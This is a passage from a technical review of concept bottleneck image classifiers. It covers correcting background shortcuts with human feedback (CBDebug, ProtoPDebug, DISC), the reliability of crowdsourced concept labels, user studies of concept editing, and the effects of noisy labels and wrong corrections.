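where u_max and u_min are the largest and smallest weights in the dataset, and γ is usually 2. If the weights ran from 0.6 to 7.1, CBDebug would alter a landbird on land with a weight of 1.1 about 85% of the time, and a landbird over water with a weight of 2.9 about 42% of the time. It would never alter the image with the largest weight.

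For the post-hoc CBM, CBDebug blends the photograph with a generated picture of one marked concept, keeping 75% of the photograph. For PIP-Net, it pastes in patches that strongly activate the marked concepts. The label stays the same, so a photograph of a waterbird over water is still labeled "waterbird" after bamboo is added. But CBDebug picks the concept at random, so it may add a beach to a photograph of a waterbird already over water, which doesn't weaken the shortcut.

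Finally, the model trains on the weighted and altered images. This changes the whole network in PIP-Net. In the post-hoc CBM, training changes only the label predictor f, so it cannot repair a concept detector that uses the background.

### Feedback from six users

Six computer science graduate students marked concepts in both models for both datasets. Enouen and Galhotra had trained each model three times from different random starting points, and two students reviewed each version. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

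| Method | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 25.8% | 52.4% | 84.5% |
| Removal only | 74.4% | 13.9% | 55.0% | 73.9% |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 33.2% | 53.3% | 84.4% |
| Removal and reweighting | 74.2% | 55.6% | 56.1% | 87.3% |
| Removal and altered images | 75.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% | 86.3% |
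| CBDebug | 79.4% | 51.9% | 57.3% | 89.3% |

CBDebug improved on the original model in all four cases and also raised average accuracy. Removing concepts without retraining helped PIP-Net slightly but made the post-hoc CBM much worse. Ordinary retraining on the same biased images had little effect in three of the four cases.

On Waterbirds, the post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy after CBDebug had a standard deviation of 16.2 points across the six sessions. The 26-point gain over the original model is large enough to distinguish from this variation, but the difference between CBDebug and reweighting alone is not, so the altered images added no measurable improvement for this model on this dataset.

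The shortcut also remained a problem after CBDebug. PIP-Net's average accuracy on Waterbirds was 93.7%, 14 points above its worst-group accuracy. On MetaShift, the gap was 25 points.

CBDebug did better than two methods that need no human feedback, Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to images that a first model misclassified. With PIP-Net on Waterbirds, Just Train Twice reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.7%, no better than the original model, and Learning from Failure reached 75.4%. Enouen and Galhotra tuned both methods by average accuracy, because tuning by worst-group accuracy would have required knowing the groups.

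### How background concepts came back

Ordinary retraining did so little because the post-hoc CBM came to rely on other background concepts in place of those removed. For waterbirds, the original model's top five concepts included "beach", "harbor" and "lake". After users removed such concepts and the model was retrained on the same images, "sea" and "water" were in the top five. For landbirds, "bamboo" replaced "forest" and "tree". On MetaShift, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase" as a sign of a cat.

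Users saw only the 10 to 30 concepts the model was using, while the full list contained hundreds. Many unused concepts described the same backgrounds in other words. As long as the background predicted the label in the training data, f could lower its error by using one of these concepts instead.

Reweighting reduces the benefit of this switch because, once waterbirds on land carry more weight, "sea" and "water" also predict the label less well, even though nobody marked them. After CBDebug, the top concepts for waterbirds were "duck-like body", "hooked seabird beak" and orange wings, eyes and nape.

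*Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a way to remove concepts or training data without retraining from scratch. This saves computation, but if the edited model approximates one trained on the same biased images, it should be just as able to use substitutes for a removed concept.

### Why deletion helped in 2022 and hurt here

Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the post-hoc CBM did poorly because it used so few concepts. PIP-Net used 100 to 200, so it had more concepts left after users removed the background ones. A post-hoc CBM with a dominant shortcut may have learned little about the birds.

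The 2022 edits were also narrower than the Waterbirds edits. Participants deleted three or four concepts for one of five classes, and the other classes kept all their weights. In Waterbirds, both classes depend on the background, and users deleted the marked concepts for the whole task.

Whether an edit appears to help also depends on how success is measured. The 2022 user study focused on the class that had lost its shortcut, so any edit that made the model predict that class more often could count as a gain. Worst-group accuracy does not reward such a change in a two-class task, because predicting "waterbird" more often causes errors on landbirds.

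Removal probably caused this kind of imbalance, as in the worked example where deleting the water weight made the model label every bird a landbird. When a language model chose the concepts to remove, the post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 2.5%, with little variation, while its average accuracy had a standard deviation of 20.7 points. We would expect this pattern if each model gave nearly every image the same label, but that label differed between models. Ordinary retraining can correct such an imbalance, which may explain why it recovered the accuracy lost through removal.

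These differences could explain the opposite results, but no experiment has varied them one at a time. It is also unclear how reliable the 2022 benefit was, because an attempt to reproduce it failed.

### A language model in place of the user

Enouen and Galhotra also used GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI language model, to classify each concept in the post-hoc CBM as either a physical attribute of the object or something that merely occurred with it. GPT-3.5-turbo marked more concepts for removal than the students did.

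This made it easy to add CelebA, which has 162,770 training photographs of faces. The task is to tell blonde from dark hair, and the shortcut is the person's sex.

| Dataset | Average, original | Average, CBDebug | Worst group, original | Worst group, CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.5% | 76.0% | 25.8% | 58.3% |
| MetaShift | 92.9% | 93.0% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| CelebA | 76.2% | 68.7% | 8.7% | 51.3% |

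On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by 42.6 points, while average accuracy fell by 7.5 points. A user who cares mostly about typical photographs might prefer the original model. Reweighting without altered images reduced average accuracy by less, to 73.9%, with a worst-group accuracy of 53.3%.

After CBDebug, the CelebA model no longer relied mainly on "male face" and "female face". The new concepts it used as signs of dark hair included "dark color" and "eyebrow", but also "granite", "mirror" and "house", which have nothing to do with hair.

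The fourth dataset, ISIC, contains images of skin lesions with seven possible shortcuts, including rulers, ink marks and gel bubbles. The measure was AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. CBDebug raised AUROC from 39.3% to 58.0%, with a standard deviation of 11.6 points. Random guessing gives 50%, so the retrained model was still far from useful for diagnosis.

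### Teaching a network to forget image patches

Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022) had earlier combined human feedback with retraining in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*. Their method, ProtoPDebug, works on networks that classify an image by comparing its parts with patches from the training data. A user looks at each learned patch and marks any that are irrelevant to one class or to all classes. The method stores a cut-out of each marked patch and retrains the network with a penalty for responding to anything similar. The user can also mark patches that the network should keep.

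In a test with five bird species, the researchers added coloured squares to the training images of three of them. With one marked cut-out for each colour, ProtoPDebug did as well as a network trained on images without the squares. A competing method did worse, even when people had outlined the relevant pixels in every training image.

Correcting natural shortcuts took several rounds. After a user marked the tree branches behind one species, the network began to rely on a chain that also appeared in photographs of that species. The chain replaced the branches much as "sea" had replaced "beach", but here the user could inspect the new patch and mark it too. Once the user accepted all the patches, the average F1 score on the five species had risen from 0.56 to 0.62. On chest X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19, where the training images contained markings that revealed the diagnosis,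 four rounds raised F1 from 0.26 to 0.54.

ProtoPDebug did not help in Enouen and Galhotra's comparison. With PIP-Net on Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 71.6%, compared with 71.9% for the original model. But they collected feedback only once per session, while Bontempelli and colleagues designed the method to continue until the user finds no more irrelevant patches. The comparison shows that CBDebug makes better use of one round of feedback, but not that it would perform better after several.

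### Finding spurious concepts without a person

Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) automated the choice of concepts in *Discover and Cure*. Their method, DISC, trains ordinary image networks using a list of concepts. It divides the images of each class into clusters and measures how strongly each cluster would push the network towards using a given concept. DISC treats the concepts whose usefulness varies most between clusters as spurious. For example, a bed helps identify cats in only some clusters, while a cat's shape should help in all of them.

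After finding a concept spuriously linked to one class, DISC blends generated pictures of that concept into images of the other classes. For example, if beds tend to occur with cats, DISC adds beds to photographs of dogs. It repeats its search for such concepts throughout training, because removing one shortcut can strengthen another. CBDebug uses DISC's concept pictures but does not choose them to offset a concept's link with a particular class.

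DISC raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.7% to 88.7%, close to the 90.6% of a method that is given every image's group. On a different version of MetaShift from the one Enouen and Galhotra used, DISC raised it from 62.1% to 73.5%. These scores come from ordinary networks without a bottleneck, so they show that such a network can do very well on Waterbirds, but not that DISC would beat CBDebug on a CBM.

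DISC still needed some human knowledge. Wu and colleagues chose which concept categories to use for each dataset. On Waterbirds, they also gave extra weight to the rare groups, which required knowing which images belonged to those groups.

Enouen and Galhotra argue that having a person choose which concepts to remove has its own value. An expert may want to keep a concept that looks spurious if its correlation with the label will hold wherever the model is used, and an automatic method cannot determine this.

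### Shortcuts that feedback cannot reach

A user can mark a shortcut only if it appears among the concepts. Enouen and Galhotra made shortcuts easier to mark by adding many backgrounds and household objects to the post-hoc CBM's list and telling the students that some concepts might be spurious. A hospital's list of medical findings would probably not include the type of scanner, and PIP-Net might have no patch that shows it.

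The concept list does not always need to name the shortcut exactly. When Wu and colleagues deleted "bamboo" and "forest" from DISC's list, it selected "canopy", "ground" and "plant" instead, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell by only 0.9 points. But the list must still contain something similar to the shortcut.

Wrong feedback can make the model worse. If a user marked "webbed feet" as irrelevant, CBDebug would give extra weight to waterbirds whose feet are hidden and train the model not to use one of its best clues. Correctly marking a concept as irrelevant could have a similar effect if the concept's score also reflects relevant features. For example, if the score for "water" also rises when the bird looks like a gull, the weights would weaken the link between gull-like birds and the label "waterbird", which the model should keep.

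Users also disagreed about which concepts to remove, especially for the post-hoc CBM. The average agreement between two students reviewing that model was 51.4% on Waterbirds and 44.8% on MetaShift, compared with 97.9% and 82.4% for PIP-Net. CBDebug still improved the post-hoc CBM, perhaps because many background concepts carry the same information, so marking "beach" or "lake" leads to similar weights.

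CBDebug treats a marked concept as irrelevant to the whole task, so unlike ProtoPDebug and the 2022 pruning method, it cannot remove a concept for one class and keep it for another. Bontempelli and colleagues give the example of snow, which is a good clue to a winter scene but not to a wolf.

Reweighting also depends on exceptions in the training data. TravelingBirds has none, so only the altered images could help there.

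Enouen and Galhotra did not test whether retraining makes later corrections more effective. It plausibly would in a linear model, because correcting a concept changes the label score in proportion to that concept's weight in f. If retraining moves weight from background concepts to bird concepts, correcting a beak concept should change the label score more.

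## How reliable human concept labels are

Enouen and Galhotra worked with real users, but most correction experiments so far have used labels stored in the dataset instead of corrections from a person. Those results apply to real use only if the stored labels resemble what a careful person would enter after looking at the image.

Recent papers still describe tests as human intervention when the corrections come from dataset labels. Under the heading "Human Intervention", *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes raising the score of every concept that the dataset labels as present. On CUB, this fixed 60.67% of the errors but made 9.92% of the correct predictions wrong. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes adding the top-ranked concept of the correct class to a text description of each image, which a person could do only if they already knew the correct class. This raised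 accuracy by 12 to 14 points on the classes the model misclassified most often.

### From one crowdworker to one label per species

Each original attribute label in CUB came from one crowdworker, not a bird expert. The workers chose from the options in each of 28 attribute groups and either marked how sure they were or marked the part as not visible. Many options are similar, so one worker might call a belly red and another reddish-brown. *Make an Omelette with Breaking Eggs* (2021) shows two similar-looking birds of the same species with quite different labels.

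Koh and colleagues dealt with this noise by majority vote. If workers marked black wings on more than half of the crows, every crow was labeled as having black wings. They acknowledge that the vote gives wrong values for some birds, because parts can be hidden and males, females and young birds of a species can look different.

Saralajew and colleagues found that workers' labels for individual photographs agree with the species labels on about 82% of values, which leaves about 20 disagreements among the 112 attributes of each photograph. Keeping only the answers that workers were sure of raised agreement to 84%. In almost two thirds of the disagreements, the worker had marked an attribute that is listed as absent for the species, as happens when a minority of a species has different plumage. In the rest, the worker had not marked an attribute that is listed as present, often because it was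 out of view.

The workers' labels are not the truth either. One photograph shows only a bird's head, but the worker also described its body and tail. (*An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) covers what happens when researchers add errors to the training labels on purpose.)

Detectors trained on the species labels match them about 95% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a detector can get far above 82% only by predicting what is typical of the species, whether or not it is visible. This slightly overstates the case, because a detector that correctly identifies what is visible will also match the species label wherever the worker made a mistake. But the choice of labels does affect which parts of the image detectors respond to. When Saralajew and colleagues trained their small-patch detectors on species labels, the score for a body concept peaked near the correct part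 of the body 18% of the time, compared with 46% when they used the workers' labels.

### Describing the species or describing the bird

Suppose a dataset has eight species and three yes-no attributes, and each species has a different combination of them. One photograph shows a brown female of a species whose males are black. Most photographs of this species show males, so the species is labeled as having black wings.

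A simulated correction therefore uses "black wings: present" as the true value for this photograph, although the bird in it does not have black wings. The correction still helps the label predictor f, which learned to associate black wings with this species. After three such corrections, f can predict the species with certainty without using any information from the photograph.

A person who looks at the photograph will enter "absent", which is correct but shifts f's prediction towards another species. If a person's answers match the species values 82% of the time, independently for each attribute, all three match in 0.82³ ≈ 55% of cases. Accuracy after full correction then falls from 100% to 55%, even if the person describes every bird correctly.

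With 112 attributes, f has more evidence to outweigh a misleading one. Even so, when Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the species from the workers' labels alone, the best was right only 37.5% of the time, whereas the species labels identify the species almost perfectly. A bird expert would presumably label more accurately than the crowdworkers, so careful corrections could raise accuracy above 37.5%.

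One small experiment used the workers' labels for the corrections too. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues trained one CBM on 25 CUB species with all 312 original attributes. Its accuracy was 39.6% without corrections, 42.5% after up to ten corrections and 70.6% after all 312. Models corrected with species labels, such as Park's, improved far faster. Those models differ from this CBM in other ways, but the gap is large enough to suggest that much of their improvement comes from the species labels.

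Koh and colleagues said in 2020 that their correction results on CUB were "still optimistic" because the simulated experts never misidentified a concept and all birds of a species shared the same values. They set every attribute of a hidden part to absent to try to avoid correcting parts that nobody could see. But this labels a hidden tail as having no colour, which is not what a person would report.

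### Where the knee labels come from

Radiologists labeled each knee X-ray individually, which avoids the problem with labels assigned by species. Two radiologists read each grade and joint-space measurement, and a third settled certain kinds of disagreement. Only one radiologist read the bone spurs and hardened bone.

The Osteoarthritis Initiative recorded spurs and hardening only for participants who had reached grade II in at least one knee at some visit, and Koh and colleagues filled in zeros for everyone else. A zero can therefore mean that a radiologist saw no spurs or that nobody recorded an answer. Every filled-in zero belongs to a knee with the lowest label, so correcting a predicted spur to zero for one of those knees gives the model information that came from the grade. This may make the ten concepts look somewhat more informative than a radiologist's fresh reading would be.

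### Letting people say how sure they are

A person who cannot see a bird's tail can only guess when asked to label its colour 0 or 1. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) let people enter probabilities instead. They recruited 89 people online, and each described two CUB photographs in all 28 attribute groups, giving 4,984 answers. Participants picked the options they thought plausible and dragged a bar to show how likely each one was. About half of the photographs were ones that several trained models had misclassified, so the resulting dataset, CUB-S, is harder than ordinary CUB.

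Collins and colleagues checked participants' answers against the average of the original labels for each species. Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, meaning options they rated at 70% were right about 70% of the time, but a few were far off. Calibration was helped by options that were easy to rate at zero, such as purple, which is a rare colour in birds. People generally gave too little probability to unlikely options and too much to likely ones, probably because they skipped minor possibilities and rounded up to 100. They rarely chose "buff", even for buff-coloured birds. They also gave considerable probability to attributes that Koh and colleagues had dropped from the list.

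Some of these apparent errors are correct labels. The averages describe the species, so a participant who correctly described an unusual bird would still count as wrong.

To use uncertain answers as corrections, someone has to decide what number "probably" stands for. In the worked example with the shortcut in the detector, f computed −4 + 8·concept, where "concept" is the value for "webbed feet". If a person says the feet are "probably not webbed" and the software converts this to a 10% chance of webbing, the probability of "waterbird" is 0.04. If the software converts it to 40%, the probability is 0.31.

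Collins and colleagues found that this choice could greatly change the accuracy of corrected concept embedding models. Accuracy also depended on whether they assumed that a worker unsure of the beak shape doubted every option or only two or three. Corrections worked much better with averages over the species than with individual workers' answers, as expected from the example with eight species.

The CUB-S answers were even harder for the models to use. Some corrections fixed a wrong species prediction, and others made a right one wrong. Collins and colleagues also tried an idealised procedure that tests every remaining concept and corrects the one that most raises the probability of the true species. Even this helped only somewhat, and it is unusable in practice because it requires knowing the species in advance.

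Training on uncertain labels helped in part. Collins and colleagues tested models that counted the ones among ten handwritten zeros and ones. They mixed each digit with its opposite and made its concept value uncertain to match. Models trained on certain labels gained much less from uncertain corrections. Training with moderate uncertainty restored much of the benefit, but too much uncertainty did harm. When the concepts covered only half of the digits, corrections lowered the standard CBM's accuracy, and uncertain corrections lowered it further.

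On CUB-S, training on uncertain labels recovered some but not all of the lost accuracy. On chest X-rays it made little difference, partly because only 5% of those labels are marked uncertain.

### Ten datasets and their labels

CUB's problems affect much of the field, since 72 of the 123 CBM papers published since 2020 that Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed used it. They also checked the ten most common datasets for three problems: noisy labels, where annotators made errors or were unsure; missing labels, such as when a part is hidden or a report does not mention a finding; and subjective concepts.

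| Dataset | Content | Papers | Noisy | Missing | Subjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Birds | 72 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AwA2 | Animals | 22 | Yes | Yes | – |
| CelebA | Faces | 21 | Yes | – | Yes |
| SkinCon | Skin lesions | 15 | Yes | – | Yes |
| Derm7pt | Skin lesions | 10 | – | – | Yes |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Osteoarthritis Initiative | Knee X-rays | 6 | Not checkable | Yes | – |
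| PH2 | Skin lesions | 4 | – | – | Yes |
| CEBaB | Restaurant reviews | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DTD | Textures | 4 | – | – | Yes |

Every dataset has at least one of the problems, but the table does not show how serious they are. A few subjective concepts may do little harm. In Derm7pt, clinicians labelled seven features of each lesion. Correcting up to five of these features raised a CBM's accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8%, so corrections can work well without class-level labels.

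### An expert who is right 80% of the time

To control the quality of the corrections, Skirzyński and colleagues generated pictures of two fictional types of robot. The type depends on features such as the mouth, the feet and whether the robot has knees, so the researchers know the true value of every feature. They compared three sources of corrections: the true values, a simulated expert who is right 80% of the time on each concept, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google language model that was given a sharper version of each picture. Before correction, the CBM's accuracy was 84.5%, compared with 88% for an ordinary network.

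| Source of corrections | Up to one concept | Up to three | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

The simulated expert helped most when limited to one correction. The software first selects the concept most likely to change the prediction. This was often "has knees", because the pictures were too coarse for the detector to identify knees better than chance. Later corrections probably concerned concepts that the detector already got right more than 80% of the time, so the expert's answers made those labels less accurate. For any concept, a correction reduces errors on average only if the person is more accurate than the detector.

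The language model also got about 80% of the concepts right overall, but its corrections didn't help because it did no better than chance on "has knees", and neither did the detector. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped the two sources' answers for this one concept, the sources' results swapped too. The usefulness of corrections therefore depends much more on the annotator's accuracy on the concepts that the detector gets wrong than on the annotator's average accuracy.

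Editing a model can also undermine later corrections, as the knees example shows. Robots of both types can have knees, so a user might reasonably forbid the model from counting knees against a type. That rule set the weight on "has knees" to zero, which made the model more accurate before corrections because it no longer relied on a guess. But correcting every concept then raised accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 without the rule.

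People can also leave concepts off the list. In another version, the list included only the six foot types in the training pictures, but 40% of the test robots had other types. With every listed concept corrected to its true value, the CBM classified 77% of those robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest.

### What people did when they could correct a model

Studies in which real people correct the concepts are rare. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin images each. A CBM provided a second opinion and showed 22 concepts, each with a slider. The model was right about 70% of these images.

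Seven of the 12 people used the sliders, making 93 changes in total. Furby and colleagues classed 48 of these as error corrections because the person moved a slider once, to nearly 0 or nearly 1. In the other 45, people set values in between or moved the same slider repeatedly, often to see how the model would respond. Only 14 changes altered the predicted diagnosis.

In a second study, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model. Of the 52 who could correct its concepts, 23 did so. Across the two studies, people agreed with the model more often when it showed its concepts, but they did not become significantly more accurate.

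In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran two much larger studies, with 705 participants after exclusions. In one, people distinguished Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows with the help of six concepts, such as "striped chest". In the other, they distinguished fraudulent emails from legitimate ones using vaguer concepts, such as "time pressure" and "operational tone". Each person judged ten items, and the model was wrong about two of them.

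Bogani and colleagues chose photographs in which all six features were visible and checked the labels by hand because they did not trust CUB's species labels. These conditions favour corrections, and the researchers did not plant a shortcut for people to find.

| | Sparrows | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong concept values that people changed | 33% | 22% |
| Right concept values that people changed | 5% | 9% |
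| People who never changed a concept | 35% | 36% |
| Accuracy without the model | 73% | 76% |
| Accuracy with the predicted label only | 79% | 81% |
| Accuracy with label and fixed concepts | 82% | 83% |
| Accuracy with label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Simulated corrections fix every wrong concept value they cover and change no right ones. Real people left two thirds of the wrong values unchanged, even for clearly visible features. They rarely changed right values, but most values are right, so even rare mistakes can outnumber the fixes. At the rates for sparrows, people remove more errors than they add only if more than about 13% of the model's concept values are wrong. For the emails, the threshold is about 29%.

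By this arithmetic, human correction would leave a typical CUB model that has 4 wrong values out of 112 with more errors, since people would fix about one wrong value and change about five correct ones. This is a rough extrapolation, because nobody asked these participants to check 112 attributes, and some of their changes may have been experiments rather than corrections.

The table gives the accuracy of people's final answers, not of the corrected model, so people could benefit from trying out changes without entering the right values. With the sparrows, they were right 88% of the time when they had changed at least one concept and 79% when they had changed none. Being able to edit concepts did not significantly improve accuracy over seeing only the predicted label until Bogani and colleagues left out the people who never edited any, which raised accuracy from 83% to 86%. The people who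 remained may simply have been more motivated. With the emails, neither changing concepts nor leaving out the people who never did so made a difference to accuracy.

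## What wrong and machine-made concept labels do to corrections

Researchers use concept labels to train the concept detector g and, in many models, the label predictor f. At test time, they often use the labels in place of a person's corrections. Wrong labels can do harm at both points. The damage depends on how many labels are wrong, and even more on whether the errors are random or correlate with something in the image.

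### Flipping labels at random

*An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* adds errors to the training labels by flipping each binary concept label with a fixed probability and, with the same probability, changing each class label to a random other class. On CUB it starts from the majority-vote labels, so after the flips two photographs of one species no longer have the same concept values. It then trains g and a linear f independently.

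| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy, no corrections | Task accuracy, every concept corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

The fall in concept accuracy means that the number of wrong concept values per bird rose from 4 to about 16. Flipping only the concept labels lowered task accuracy without corrections almost as much as flipping both kinds of label.

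With up to 20% label noise, correcting every concept hid most of the loss in accuracy. At 40%, the model trained on noisy labels was less accurate with every concept corrected than the model trained on clean labels was with no corrections.

### Why true values do not repair the label predictor

A full set of corrections gives f only true values, so any remaining error must come from f, which was trained on the flipped labels.

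A rough calculation shows how weak the training signal for f was. CUB has about 30 training photographs per species. At 40% noise, about 18 of the 30 photographs labeled as a given species really show it, and 12 show other birds. If the species has an attribute that almost no other species shares, the noisy labels mark that attribute present in 60% of the 18 photographs and 40% of the 12, or 52% overall. They mark an attribute that none of these birds have as present in 40% of the photographs. Clean labels would give 100% and 0%.

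With only 30 photographs, such a percentage varies by about 9 points by chance, which can easily mask a gap of 12 points. As a result, f will give some attributes too little weight or a weight of the wrong sign. At 10% noise, the figures are 82% and 10%, and chance variation is very unlikely to mask a gap of 72 points. This is consistent with the 98.4% in the table.

At 40% noise, f gave "grey back" almost no weight for Le Conte's sparrow, although it had been one of the five most important concepts for that species in the clean model. A person who correctly sets "grey back" to present would therefore barely change the score for that species.

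Since 52% is still more than 40%, f would learn the right weights despite the noise if it had enough photographs. AwA2, the animal dataset, has about twelve times as many photographs per class as CUB, and at 20% noise task accuracy fell by only 4 points on AwA2, compared with 24 on CUB. But the two datasets differ in other ways, and at 40% noise accuracy on AwA2 also fell by more than half.

At 40% noise, the joint model on CUB kept a task accuracy of 50.1%, compared with 4.0% for the independent model, but its concept accuracy fell to 57.3%. Someone comparing the models by task accuracy would choose the joint one, even though replacing its predicted concept values with the true ones could easily make its task predictions worse, as it did in the knee model with λ = 0.01.

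### The concepts that suffer most

The flips affected every concept equally often, but they reduced accuracy more for some concepts than for others. For each species, the researchers call a concept susceptible if its accuracy fell by more than the average. About 23% of concepts were susceptible. At 40% noise, g correctly predicted 39.6% of the susceptible values and 98.6% of the others.

For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights in the clean model's f were all susceptible.

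The researchers suspect that these concepts are more ambiguous, and they note that flipping makes rare attributes look common. Rarity could explain much of the pattern. If 10% of birds have an attribute, flipping 40% of the labels marks it present in 42% of photographs. A detector that had learned nothing about the attribute would match the most labels by always predicting "absent", and so would be wrong about every bird that has it. If so, the susceptible concepts are mostly the attributes that a species actually has, which would explain how accuracy on them could drop below 50%.

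Because the damage is concentrated, a few well-chosen corrections can undo much of it. At 20% noise, correcting ten concepts in random order raised task accuracy from 50.3% to 62.1%, while correcting g's ten least certain predictions raised it to 82.0%. At 40% noise, correcting the ten least certain predictions raised accuracy only from 4.0% to 10.7%, because f could no longer use the true values.

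The researchers also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps the error low even after the worst small change to the model's parameters, rather than only at the parameters themselves. This makes it harder for the model to memorise individual wrong labels. On CUB it raised task accuracy by 4.7 points with no noise, 3.9 points at 20% noise and 1.0 point at 40%. Because the gain was largest without noise, the method looks more like a general improvement on this dataset than a specific remedy for wrong labels. Combined with ten uncertainty-guided corrections, it reached 85.1% at 20% noise.

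### Errors that follow the background

The main weakness of these experiments is that their random label flips are unrelated to the image. But an annotator who marks hidden feet as webbed whenever the bird is on a lake, as in an earlier example, makes an error that occurs only over water, so g can learn to reproduce it.

Suppose a training set has 500 waterbirds, all with webbed feet, and 500 landbirds, none with webbed feet. As in the earlier example, 88% of each class appears against its typical background. One annotator looks at the feet but enters the wrong answer at random 12% of the time. Another looks only at the background and writes "webbed" whenever there is water. Each annotator produces 120 wrong labels.

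| | Random errors | Errors that follow the background |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 120 | 120 |
| Labels that match the feet | 88% | 88% |
| Labels that match the background | 79% | 100% |
| What g learns to look for | Feet | Water |
| Predicted concept for a landbird over water | Not webbed | Webbed |

More photographs make g better when the label errors are random, because the feet remain the best clue. When the errors follow the background, more photographs only reinforce g's mistaken reliance on water, which fits the labels perfectly.

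A test set labelled the same way would rank the two detectors in the wrong order. The detector that looks at feet would have 88% concept accuracy, and the one that looks at water would have 100%.

Simulated corrections would also fail, because the second annotator's stored label for a landbird over water is "webbed", and replacing the prediction with that label changes nothing. A person who looks at the feet would still correct the prediction. An f trained on either set of labels gives a waterbird probability of 0.88 when the concept is present and 0.12 when it is absent, so this correction lowers the landbird's waterbird probability from 0.88 to 0.12. A person with the annotator's habit would look at the lake and confirm the error.

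Guessing from the background does damage even when the annotator does it only for photographs that hide the feet. If half of the photographs hide them, 6% of the labels are wrong, but g can match every label by using the feet where they are visible and the water where they are not.

*An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* includes three less random kinds of label error. The researchers flipped concepts together with their neighbours in the list, flipped them within groups such as wing colour, and flipped them only in images whose class label they had also changed. At 40% noise, the first two lowered concept accuracy slightly more than independent flips did, but the overall pattern stayed the same. None of the three depends on what the photograph shows, so g cannot learn a shortcut from them as it does from the lake.

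An annotator who cannot see the feet can also leave the label blank, which seems to reduce accuracy much less than guessing. Park deleted 70% of the concept labels in CUB at random and trained on the rest. A standard CBM with yes-or-no concepts had a task accuracy of 65.5%, compared with 67.3% when it had all the labels. In the other experiment, flipping 20% of the labels lowered accuracy by 24 points. The models differ, and labels for hidden feet would not be missing at random, but the gap is large enough to suggest that leaving a blank is better than guessing.

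### A loss that trusts the labels less

Some wrong labels come from the training procedure. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* that training usually crops images at random. If a crop cuts off a white tail, the label still says the tail is there, and training then rewards g for guessing the tail from the rest of the picture.

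The usual training loss treats each concept label as correct. For their remedy, Penaloza and colleagues assume only that the label is better than a value drawn from g's own current prediction. If g gives "white tail" a probability of 0.7, the method draws "present" 70% of the time. Training pushes g towards the label only when the draw and the label disagree.

Let p be the probability that g gives to the labelled value. The usual loss pushes g towards that value with strength 1 − p, and the new loss with an average strength of (1 − p)². When g gives both values equal probability (p = 0.5), the strength falls from 0.5 to an average of 0.25, so a wrong label moves g half as far on average.

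The protection is weaker when g is confident and right but the label is wrong, which is where one might want it most. In that case p might be 0.1, and the push falls only from 0.9 to 0.81. The same formula also weakens the push from correct labels, so it does not by itself establish that training will end with better concepts. In experiments, however, Penaloza and colleagues report that their loss outperformed the usual one on three real datasets, with and without added noise. They also report that wrong concept labels can reduce performance by as much as 25%.

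This loss probably does not help when the annotator judges by the lake. Once g predicts "webbed" over water, its draws agree with the wrong labels, so training does not correct it. No loss computed only from the images and these labels can identify feet as the intended clue.

### When the corrections are wrong

People also make mistakes when they correct a finished model. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* tested the effect of such mistakes by entering wrong values on purpose. Models trained on clean labels tolerated a few of them, but models trained on noisy labels lost much more accuracy from the same mistakes.

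Park tested whether a model can limit the harm from wrong corrections. A simulated person answered questions about CUB concepts, and each answer had a 10% or 20% chance of being wrong. The models either treated every answer as correct or gave it less weight based on the true error rate. The table gives task accuracy averaged over the sequence of corrections, from none to all.

| Model | No wrong answers | 10% wrong, trusted | 10% wrong, discounted | 20% wrong, trusted | 20% wrong, discounted |
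|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with yes-or-no concepts | 96.0% | 92.9% | 83.4% | 83.0% | 75.5% |
| Stochastic CBM | 98.0% | 94.2% | 91.1% | 82.7% | 84.0% |
| Park's model | 99.3% | 95.9% | 97.4% | 82.3% | 93.7% |

When the models treated answers as correct even though 20% of them were wrong, linking concepts no longer gave an advantage, because the links also spread the mistakes.

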